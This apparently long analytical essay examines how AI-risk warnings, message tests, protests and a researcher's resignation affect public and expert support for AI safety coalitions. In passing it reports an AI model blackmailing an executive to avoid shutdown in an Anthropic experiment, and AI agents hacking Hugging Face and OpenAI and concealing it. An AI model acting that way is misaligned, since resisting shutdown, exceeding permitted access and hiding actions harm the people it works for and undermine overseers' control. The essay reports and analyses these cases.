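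*Deep honesty* allows a speaker to leave out a subject that would take too long to explain, as long as the listener knows that something is missing. The mild letter would meet this standard with only one more sentence, saying that the sender thinks the long-term danger is much worse and would be glad to explain why.

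## Do alarming messages win over the public?

Elected governments are more likely to act on an issue when many voters care about it, so an advocacy coalition that wants new laws on AI needs many supporters outside AI research. But researchers see the same headlines and videos as everyone else, and a message that wins over a large audience may strike them as hype.

Blame should also affect the public differently. A nurse who reads that AI developers are gambling with everyone's lives is being told that somebody else is reckless, and many people are ready to believe this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% said that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% said that they do.

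### Concern and salience

Polls find that many Americans worry about AI. In October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect workers. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

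The polls differ on how partisan this worry is. CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in another September poll.

These answers measure concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about AI. Salience is how important an issue is to them compared with other issues, and AI's salience is very low. Only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue in Gallup's polls, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose two authors reject warnings of existential risk. They suspect that most of these people are thinking of something like a new data centre in their town. Gallup's question may understate AI's salience, because AI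 could be third on many people's lists without showing up in the results. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public in their five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Voters can sincerely say that controlling AI is extremely important and still vote based on candidates' positions on rent. Legislators can ignore these voters' opinions of AI without losing their votes, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials then settle the policy among themselves. If this is right, a campaign gains little by making people more worried about AI. It needs them to care more about AI than about some of their other concerns.

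People can be very concerned about AI without supporting every demand. Respondents to the CBS News survey wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries.

### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would move people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists worried about AI, so they had no wish to play down the danger.

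They then showed 1,063 Americans four of the 18 messages at a time and asked them to pick the strongest and the weakest. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 of these questions and so saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth out of six.

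Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three ideas from psychology, though they concede that nobody has shown that any of them applies to AI. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation looks the weakest, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death but did moderately well, and the meta-analyses of fear appeals found that frightening messages usually persuade. The third fits better, since most people can picture a bomb but not an AI takeover.

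The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". When people have to choose between messages, some theme must come last, even if every message makes them more willing to act. The scores are relative, and every group saw a message, so the test can't measure how many extra signatures any theme would produce. It also recorded only what people said would move them, not whether they signed anything.

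The wording of the messages is another difficulty. They were about equally long, but they differed in tactic as well as theme. Some warned of a risk, some appealed to what most people think, and others told a brief story. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than tactic, but each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the average considerably. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did badly enough to do this. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. The extinction messages might also have done better if they had been better written.

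Even job loss, the winning theme, may not bring people into politics. Participants in focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political matter. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already recognise and using the resulting pressure to win broad safeguards, such as testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help protect against a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could stall once it had won a narrow measure such as age limits on chatbots. The proposal to describe AI to researchers as unreliable software has the same weakness.

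### What happens when people read a whole warning

A single sentence in a survey is unlikely to make extinction believable. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages of articles for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and asked for their opinions of AI before and after the reading. They kept the 815 people who passed a reading test.

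Of the 815 people, 97 read warnings. The warnings were an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened an executive with blackmail. The other 718 read neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend films and products.

The warnings changed some opinions. On five-point scales, readers' average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (10% of the scale's range), and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (8%).

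Hou and colleagues analysed this group's answers on their own, but the neutral readers offer a useful comparison. They became slightly more positive on both questions, by about 0.10 and 0.19 points if we average the four neutral groups. Compared with them, the people who read the warnings shifted by:

- effect on society: −0.40 − 0.10 = −0.50
- confidence in safety testing: −0.32 − 0.19 = −0.51

Half a point is also what Hou and colleagues treat as a small but meaningful effect. The comparison matters most for safety testing, because participants answered different questions about it before and after the reading, and the second set may have been easier to agree with.

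The questions about losing control of AI also changed, and the later ones were more extreme. For example, one asked whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among those who had read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the neutral groups. The warnings may have made people more worried about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been, though Hou and colleagues did not test this. Readers did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers.

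The study mainly tested human-like language. Half of the neutral readers saw phrases such as "how they think", and the rest saw substitutes such as "the mechanisms behind them". This made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no meaningful effect and the other was inconclusive. For the general public, then, what a text claims about AI seems to matter more than whether it describes AI as a mind or a machine. Advocates who change their vocabulary but not their claims may therefore do little to make their warnings more acceptable.

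In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who are asked how much they have changed tend to give the answer they think the questioner wants. By contrast, the machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's study gave an article by Cotra some of their lowest ratings, so Cotra's way of explaining the problem may appeal to the public but irritate experts.

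These experiments leave out the hardest part of public persuasion, which is getting people to read the message. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and tested whether they had understood the articles, but few people would read eight pages about extinction outside a study. The experiments also ended within minutes of the reading, so nobody knows how many participants felt the same a month later.

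### An evening at Harvard

The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose to attend. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

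About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (61%) did not change their answer. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
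|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The newcomers' results are encouraging for defenders of bluntness, since the title is about as blunt as a title can be. None of them became less worried. But the 60% figure represents only nine of 15 people, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been among them. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from sitting in a room where most people were already alarmed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous.

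Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, he and Kestin also reported the unfavourable result among the experts.

The evening doesn't show that blunt warnings backfire with experts, nor is it evidence that they work. None of the ten experts moved up and two moved down. If each had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none would (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). The ten had also rated themselves as experts on the arguments about existential risk, and were not necessarily AI researchers. People who already know an argument well have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

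### Buying an audience

Some groups now pay to reach people who would never attend such a talk. The advocacy group ControlAI sponsors videos by popular online creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* received 1.8 million.

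These numbers show that creators can attract an audience, but not what that audience thought afterwards. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. His viewers might find the warning more credible because he has no stake in it, or they might share his doubts.

Competition for views also rewards the kind of exaggeration that researchers complain about. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video of his that had flopped, on an experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. A researcher who knew that the experiment was an artificial simulation could still reasonably feel that the new title misled people.

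Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, found that strangers in bars and airports were curious when he told them, "I think we might all die." The field's technical vocabulary was not useful to them. His experience suggests that an alarming message can start a conversation with people whose careers it doesn't threaten. However, strangers who were bored or annoyed may have been too polite to tell him.

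### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

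His message was grave and accusing, like the fourth letter to the doctoral student, but it came from an insider who had just quit his job. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with him and said that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Coxon's story drew far more attention than the incidents that preceded it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face over the summer had also hacked OpenAI, without telling anyone. AI as Normal Technology describes the coverage of these attacks as a smattering of headlines, orders of magnitude less than Coxon later received. It finds this unsurprising, because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

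People had warned of extinction many times before, so severity alone cannot explain why this warning was different. AI as Normal Technology gives two reasons. The first is that many people in AI safety were already anxious and eager to speak to journalists, and the resignation gave them an occasion to do so. The second is that the public learned that many executives thought AI had a high chance of causing a catastrophe and were racing to build it anyway. This second reason is more about blame than severity, because readers could easily see what was wrong with taking a risk that you believe might kill everyone, even if they couldn't judge whether an AI might escape control.

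The effect of this attention is harder to determine. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* credits Coxon's claims with prompting Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. But the executives had other reasons, since their employees had already asked in July for the means to slow down, and the companies had just disclosed several alarming incidents. The polls from later that month and October can't isolate Coxon's effect either, because people were reacting to all these events at once.

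### The suspicion of hype

Coxon expected some people to doubt his motives and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," but many thought it was one. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that a popular explanation was that the warnings were a "psyop" (a covert attempt to manipulate the public), hype, or a scheme to obtain regulations that would suit the companies. So many safety advocates backed Coxon so quickly that some observers concluded they had coordinated their support. The newsletter considers the warnings sincere but mistaken, and doubts that the advocates coordinated.

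The suspicion is understandable because a company that says its product could take over the world is also boasting about it. Hubinger's reply may have made the suspicion worse. Although someone who trusted him would have seen a senior employee confirming the danger, a cynic might wonder why a company would let its staff say such things unless it gained from them. A gentler tone would not have helped much, since the cynic's complaint is about who profits.

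Political opponents also attacked the people behind the warnings. The US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" that month. Both responses can reduce support for a coalition, though neither resembles the defensiveness of a scientist whose work is under attack. People who think the whole affair is a trick will discount the next warning, whoever gives it.

### How the tests and the resignation fit together

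The message test suggests that existential risk is the worst subject for a campaign, yet a warning about existential risk became the biggest AI safety story of the year. Both can be true because Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, while the resignation shows only that people paid attention. Someone can follow a dramatic story for a week without signing a petition. The 2023 statement on extinction also drew attention, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it came out and then stayed very low.

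A news story also contains much more than a message. Participants in the test read a single sentence with no event behind it, while Coxon's warning was part of a story about a person, a sacrifice and an accusation. In the 11 months between the test and the warning, AI had also improved a great deal, and AI agents had begun to break into other companies' systems.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that a real event can make a warning much more persuasive. The research firm Engagious played messages to conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The July script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face attack, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative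 and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a sizable persuasive effect. Participants who had regarded catastrophe as conjecture now thought it plausible, and many were horrified.

The new script also openly acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that it is dehumanising. Given these other changes and the small size of focus groups, the attack may not fully explain the result. The result still makes sense, because people who distrust technology executives have no reason to accept their predictions, whereas a system that has already deceived its makers is evidence that doesn't depend on those predictions.

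Most of these participants had never heard of the attack before, which had attracted little notice even though it made the danger believable. Coxon's resignation attracted more notice but left many people unsure whether to believe in the danger. A campaign could tell people who had heard of Coxon what the agents had done. That would also suit researchers, who have repeatedly asked for evidence in place of speculation.

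However, the Engagious script began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the attack, and only then reached the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity. Participants in July had supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Advocates who want only these policies may not need to mention extinction to the public, but those who want an international halt probably do, because concerns about jobs and privacy give people no obvious reason to stop AI everywhere.

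## Do confrontational groups help or harm moderate ones?

Advocates who want testing rules and advocates who want a permanent ban both warn the public about AI, so each group may gain or lose from what the other does. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, after the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics or demands. The radical flank may help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous or ridiculous.

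Confrontational groups could help or harm moderate ones. A legislator who has watched protesters block a company's doors may be relieved to meet a lobbyist who only wants independent audits, while another may assume that the lobbyist is allied with the protesters.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement?

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of donations to American civil rights organisations. Many people believed that black radicals had harmed the movement by provoking a white backlash. To test this, Haines tracked the income of seven major organisations from the 1950s to 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He counted money from outside sources such as churches, labour unions, foundations and corporations, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's 1990 review of Haines's later book.

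Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups such as the NAACP as radical groups became more prominent. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argues that radicalism also furthered many of the goals that moderate black leaders were pursuing.

Donations are in one respect better evidence than opinion polls, because giving costs money. But civil rights were in the news throughout the 1960s, so donations to moderate groups might have risen anyway. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out that cause and effect can also run the other way. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already getting more public attention.

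The groups Haines treated as radical included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which few people would call radical today. In the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines explains that a group's radicalism depends on how legitimate the relevant audience considers its aims, language and tactics. A nurse and a machine-learning professor might therefore disagree about which AI groups are radical.

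### Experiments on extreme protest

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia, and covered movements on the left and the right, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns. Participants supported a movement less when its activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, and this depended little on their previous politics.

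The answers best fitted the explanation that people saw the actions as immoral, felt less connected to the activists and stopped identifying with them. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, also counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic and found that activists expected such tactics to win popular support.

Two of the same researchers then studied how one group affects another in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg had each participant read about two groups, one after the other. They varied the first group's tactics and demands separately but described the second, moderate group the same way to everyone.

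The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The first group wanted either kinder farming or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches, or it blocked traffic, threw animal blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched, or they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

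The table shows average support for the moderate group, on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and a 100-point scale in the second.

| Experiment | First group's demands | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate | Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate | Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

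Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations on average. People saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suggest this may be because the public sees a group's actions as more reliable evidence than its stated aims.

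In the table, the moderates also appear to have benefited less when the first group combined radical tactics with radical demands. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially in the climate experiment, but it is worth testing because some real groups combine the two.

These results agree with the earlier ones more than the titles suggest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff measured support for the people who used extreme tactics, and Simpson and colleagues also found that this support fell. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. Extreme protest can therefore make its organisers less popular while slightly increasing support for their more moderate allies.

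The two papers do disagree about whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that they reduced support for animal welfare or climate policy in general. This may be because their participants had just read about a moderate group, so people who disliked the radicals could still feel that the cause had sensible supporters.

The design probably also favoured the moderates because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the difference between them obvious. Someone who sees a blockade on the news and hears from a think tank months later may remember only that both were worried about AI. Nobody in the experiments claimed that the two groups were secretly allies, but a movement's real opponents have an incentive to. Simpson and colleagues write that such claims could weaken the benefit to moderates or even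 reverse it.

Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent benefits. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had 485 people in Britain read about a dispute over sustainable food at a university, and 455 people in the United States read about a campaign against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. In two studies with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but did not detectably reduce support for the wider climate movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

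In all these experiments, every participant reads about the protest. James Ozden, who has led the British research group Social Change Lab, objects that this leaves out the main reason for extreme tactics, which is to get noticed. In his critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he argues that an act that persuades a smaller share of the people who see it may still do more good if far more people see it. This is a fair objection, but a bigger audience helps only if the act makes the average viewer more supportive, and it does harm if the act makes them more hostile.

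### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Ozden also co-wrote *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), which studied a real protest. The British group Just Stop Oil had told Social Change Lab when it would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, so the polling company YouGov could survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November 2022, before the week of protests, and question 1,415 of the same people again afterwards.

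Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but about ten days of ordinary news could have caused a change of that size. The more important finding is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

Social Change Lab's own write-up gives enough detail to estimate how much of the change this link could explain. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth:

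0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

Average support rose by 0.06 points, and the link accounts for only about a third of that rise even if it is entirely causal. The UN climate conference COP27 began during the same fortnight and may have caused much of the rest. The conference could also have produced some of the link, because people who started following climate news would have heard more about both organisations.

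Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. There were some signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies among people who did not identify with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who did. This pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at changes over the fortnight.

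Social Change Lab warns that moderates may benefit only if the movement is large and people can easily tell its factions apart. An AI protest group that few people have heard of cannot make other groups look moderate by comparison, whereas 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of the protests.

### The confrontational groups in AI

PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Around 300 people attended its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Stop AI wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently, and its members break the law in protest. In February 2025 they sat in front of OpenAI's doors in San Francisco, demanding that the company shut down, and police arrested three people for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization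 protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on its managers and employees "to immediately stop their reckless actions". Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting, while the other two continued.

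Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, which marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in March 2026. He said nearly 200 people took part and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer estimated the turnout at a few dozen to a couple of hundred. The group's one demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on more powerful models if every other major company credibly does the same.

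This is a mild demand by the movement's standards. When a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause that January, he replied, "I think so." Despite this modest demand, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei at the group's next march, on 11 July, as Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports.

Stop AI has both radical demands and radical tactics, which the experiments treated separately. PauseAI's demand is ambitious, but its marches count as moderate tactics in the experiments. If the public reacts as Simpson's participants did, blockades by Stop AI might make PauseAI look more reasonable, while PauseAI's call for a pause would do little to help or harm a think tank that wants audits.

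In practice, people may not distinguish moderate groups from confrontational ones. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers spoke at a rally outside its headquarters. Stop AI then blockaded the building, and police arrested four people. The local television station covered the rally and the blockade in one story, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). Viewers might have contrasted the researchers with the people arrested, or they might have remembered only a protest that ended in arrests.

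### What Social Change Lab found about AI

Social Change Lab extended its work to AI in 2025 with a report by Cathy Rogers and colleagues, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* It concluded that most advocacy on AI safety had been "insider-focused", slow and cut off from the wider public. It argued that social movements could put useful pressure on companies and governments, because AI was developing quickly and most people wanted more caution.

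*Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) listed what a movement needs: shared grievances, an event that makes the danger feel real, leaders with a compelling story, money and a political opening. It argued that AI safety was short of most of these. People were enjoying their chatbots, it said, no disaster had spurred them to act, and even Geoffrey Hinton's warnings had soon dropped out of the news.

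Later events offer a rough check on the second ingredient. On 17 September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon's much-publicised resignation, Stop the AI Race marched again. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that only dozens of people came. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that about two dozen attended the San Francisco part of a national walkout in October. The marches in March and July were bigger, but they took place on Saturdays, while the later protests were on working days. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that the publicity had produced a mass movement.

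Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from having groups with very different tactics. She added that this works because they agree on an overall goal, which people worried about AI do not. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, fears the opposite effect. He believes that a popular movement will expose reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters", as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

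Rogers draws on research into other movements, and Leicht makes a prediction about this one. Neither has evidence of what AI protests have done to moderate AI groups. Social Change Lab is not a neutral judge of protest, since its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which gives money to disruptive climate groups. Its methods therefore deserve close scrutiny, which is easier because it has published its data and analysis plan.

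Its newer research on AI tests how people respond to different messages. In a randomised trial in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, and human extinction did the least to make them willing to act. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, the group has also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. These results could help organisers choose a message, but they don't show whether confrontational protests help or harm moderate groups.

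*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues challenges to AI and how their targets responded. It includes the hunger strike at Anthropic alongside cases in which protesters got what they wanted. In 2018, Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. In 2024, the town of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from its permitted land uses after residents objected. Google needed its employees and the town's aldermen needed votes, whereas Anthropic can operate without the hunger striker's approval. The catalogue helps readers see who has leverage over whom, but it cannot measure how the hunger strike affected opinions of other AI safety groups.

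### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and federal weapons offences. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at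 OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and details about his mental health emerged in court.

PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the organisation. He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). When he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. It is not known why the suspect turned from writing to violence, or whether any group's language influenced him.

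Police arrested two other people within 48 hours for allegedly shooting at Altman's house, then released them while investigating. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

No study has measured how these incidents affected support for AI safety groups. The animal rights and climate experiments suggest that moderates can benefit even when the radicals are violent, but only if people see the two as separate. PauseAI's condemnation should have helped people see that separation, but the coverage may not have, since the headline of The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the suspect a likely follower of the group. Altman said that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. His request to tone down rhetoric applies to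 lawful critics as well as violent ones.

Some members of the public approved of the attack. Transformer found users on Instagram and Reddit joking about it and offering to pay the suspect's bail, though such comments do not represent public opinion. People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack. Most Americans still thought in October that AI was developing too fast, so the attack had evidently not made concern about AI disreputable, but this does not show whether any organisation lost supporters because of it.

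### What happens to the people inside the building?

Many of the protests address the staff of AI companies directly, as Reichstadter's did. The marchers in September 2026 called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. Some of the people who walk past these protests are people more moderate advocates want to recruit, consult or persuade to speak up. Those who defend deliberately stigmatizing the work would accept some resentment among them if it made the work less respectable.

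News reports of the protests mostly quote organisers and marchers, so little is known about what employees thought of them. Some researchers have joined in. Aleesa Carbo, a student on a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, attended the July march because she was worried about how fast companies were moving. She said demonstrations alone might not be enough but could encourage people to contact their representatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The former employees at the November rally also thought protest was worthwhile. However, we can't learn from the people who attended how many of their colleagues the protests put off.

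In October 2026, Marketplace visited a picnic that a community organiser had arranged in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Elliot Callender, who had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month, talked there with Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company. She described safety as an engineering problem, and he strongly disagreed. He wanted a complete stop to advanced AI, while she wanted better security and international cooperation to slow the race. His position had not made her reject every kind of slowdown, but someone who couldn't stand protesters probably wouldn't have come to the picnic.

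The July statement by AI company employees is better evidence, because it involved many more people. It came after ten months of hunger strikes and marches outside their offices. If these protests had made the subject of slowing down unacceptable to staff, far fewer would have signed. But the protests may not have encouraged anyone to sign, because news of the Hugging Face attack had just given employees a more obvious reason to do so.

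Researchers, like the public, might find a moderate policy institute more sensible after protesters chant outside their office. But there are reasons to doubt that the experiments apply to researchers. Moderates gained support in those experiments because participants identified with them, and a researcher who feels under attack may not identify with anyone who shares the attackers' cause. Researchers are also more likely than the public to read what each group is asking for. Simpson and colleagues suspected that tactics matter more than demands mainly to people who are not closely involved, so a call for a permanent ban might affect a researcher's view of the movement even if it doesn't affect the public's.

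A research team could study this much as Social Change Lab studied Just Stop Oil. Protest organisers usually announce their dates in advance, so the team could survey AI researchers before and after a march and ask what they think of several moderate organisations. Staff of the same companies in other cities, who would not have walked past the protesters, could serve as a comparison group.

The evidence so far does not cover the audience that matters most for recruitment. In the climate experiment, participants read that activists had thrown stones at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees, and then said how they felt about a more moderate group. Very few of them are likely to have worked for such a company. An AI safety organisation that hopes to hire researchers from OpenAI needs to know how employees of the targeted companies would feel about the moderate group.

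## Which framings have joined groups, and which have split them?

Moderate and confrontational AI safety groups at least agree that AI could get out of control. Many other people who want to restrain AI doubt this, or care more about biased software, lost jobs or the power of technology companies. A coalition that hopes to pass laws needs some of these people, but a framing that attracts one group may put off another.

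### Why coalitions hold together or break up

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s to explain why some policy disputes last for decades. He sorted beliefs into three levels by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs concern basic values and human nature. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, such as how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare matters most. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which agency should enforce a rule.

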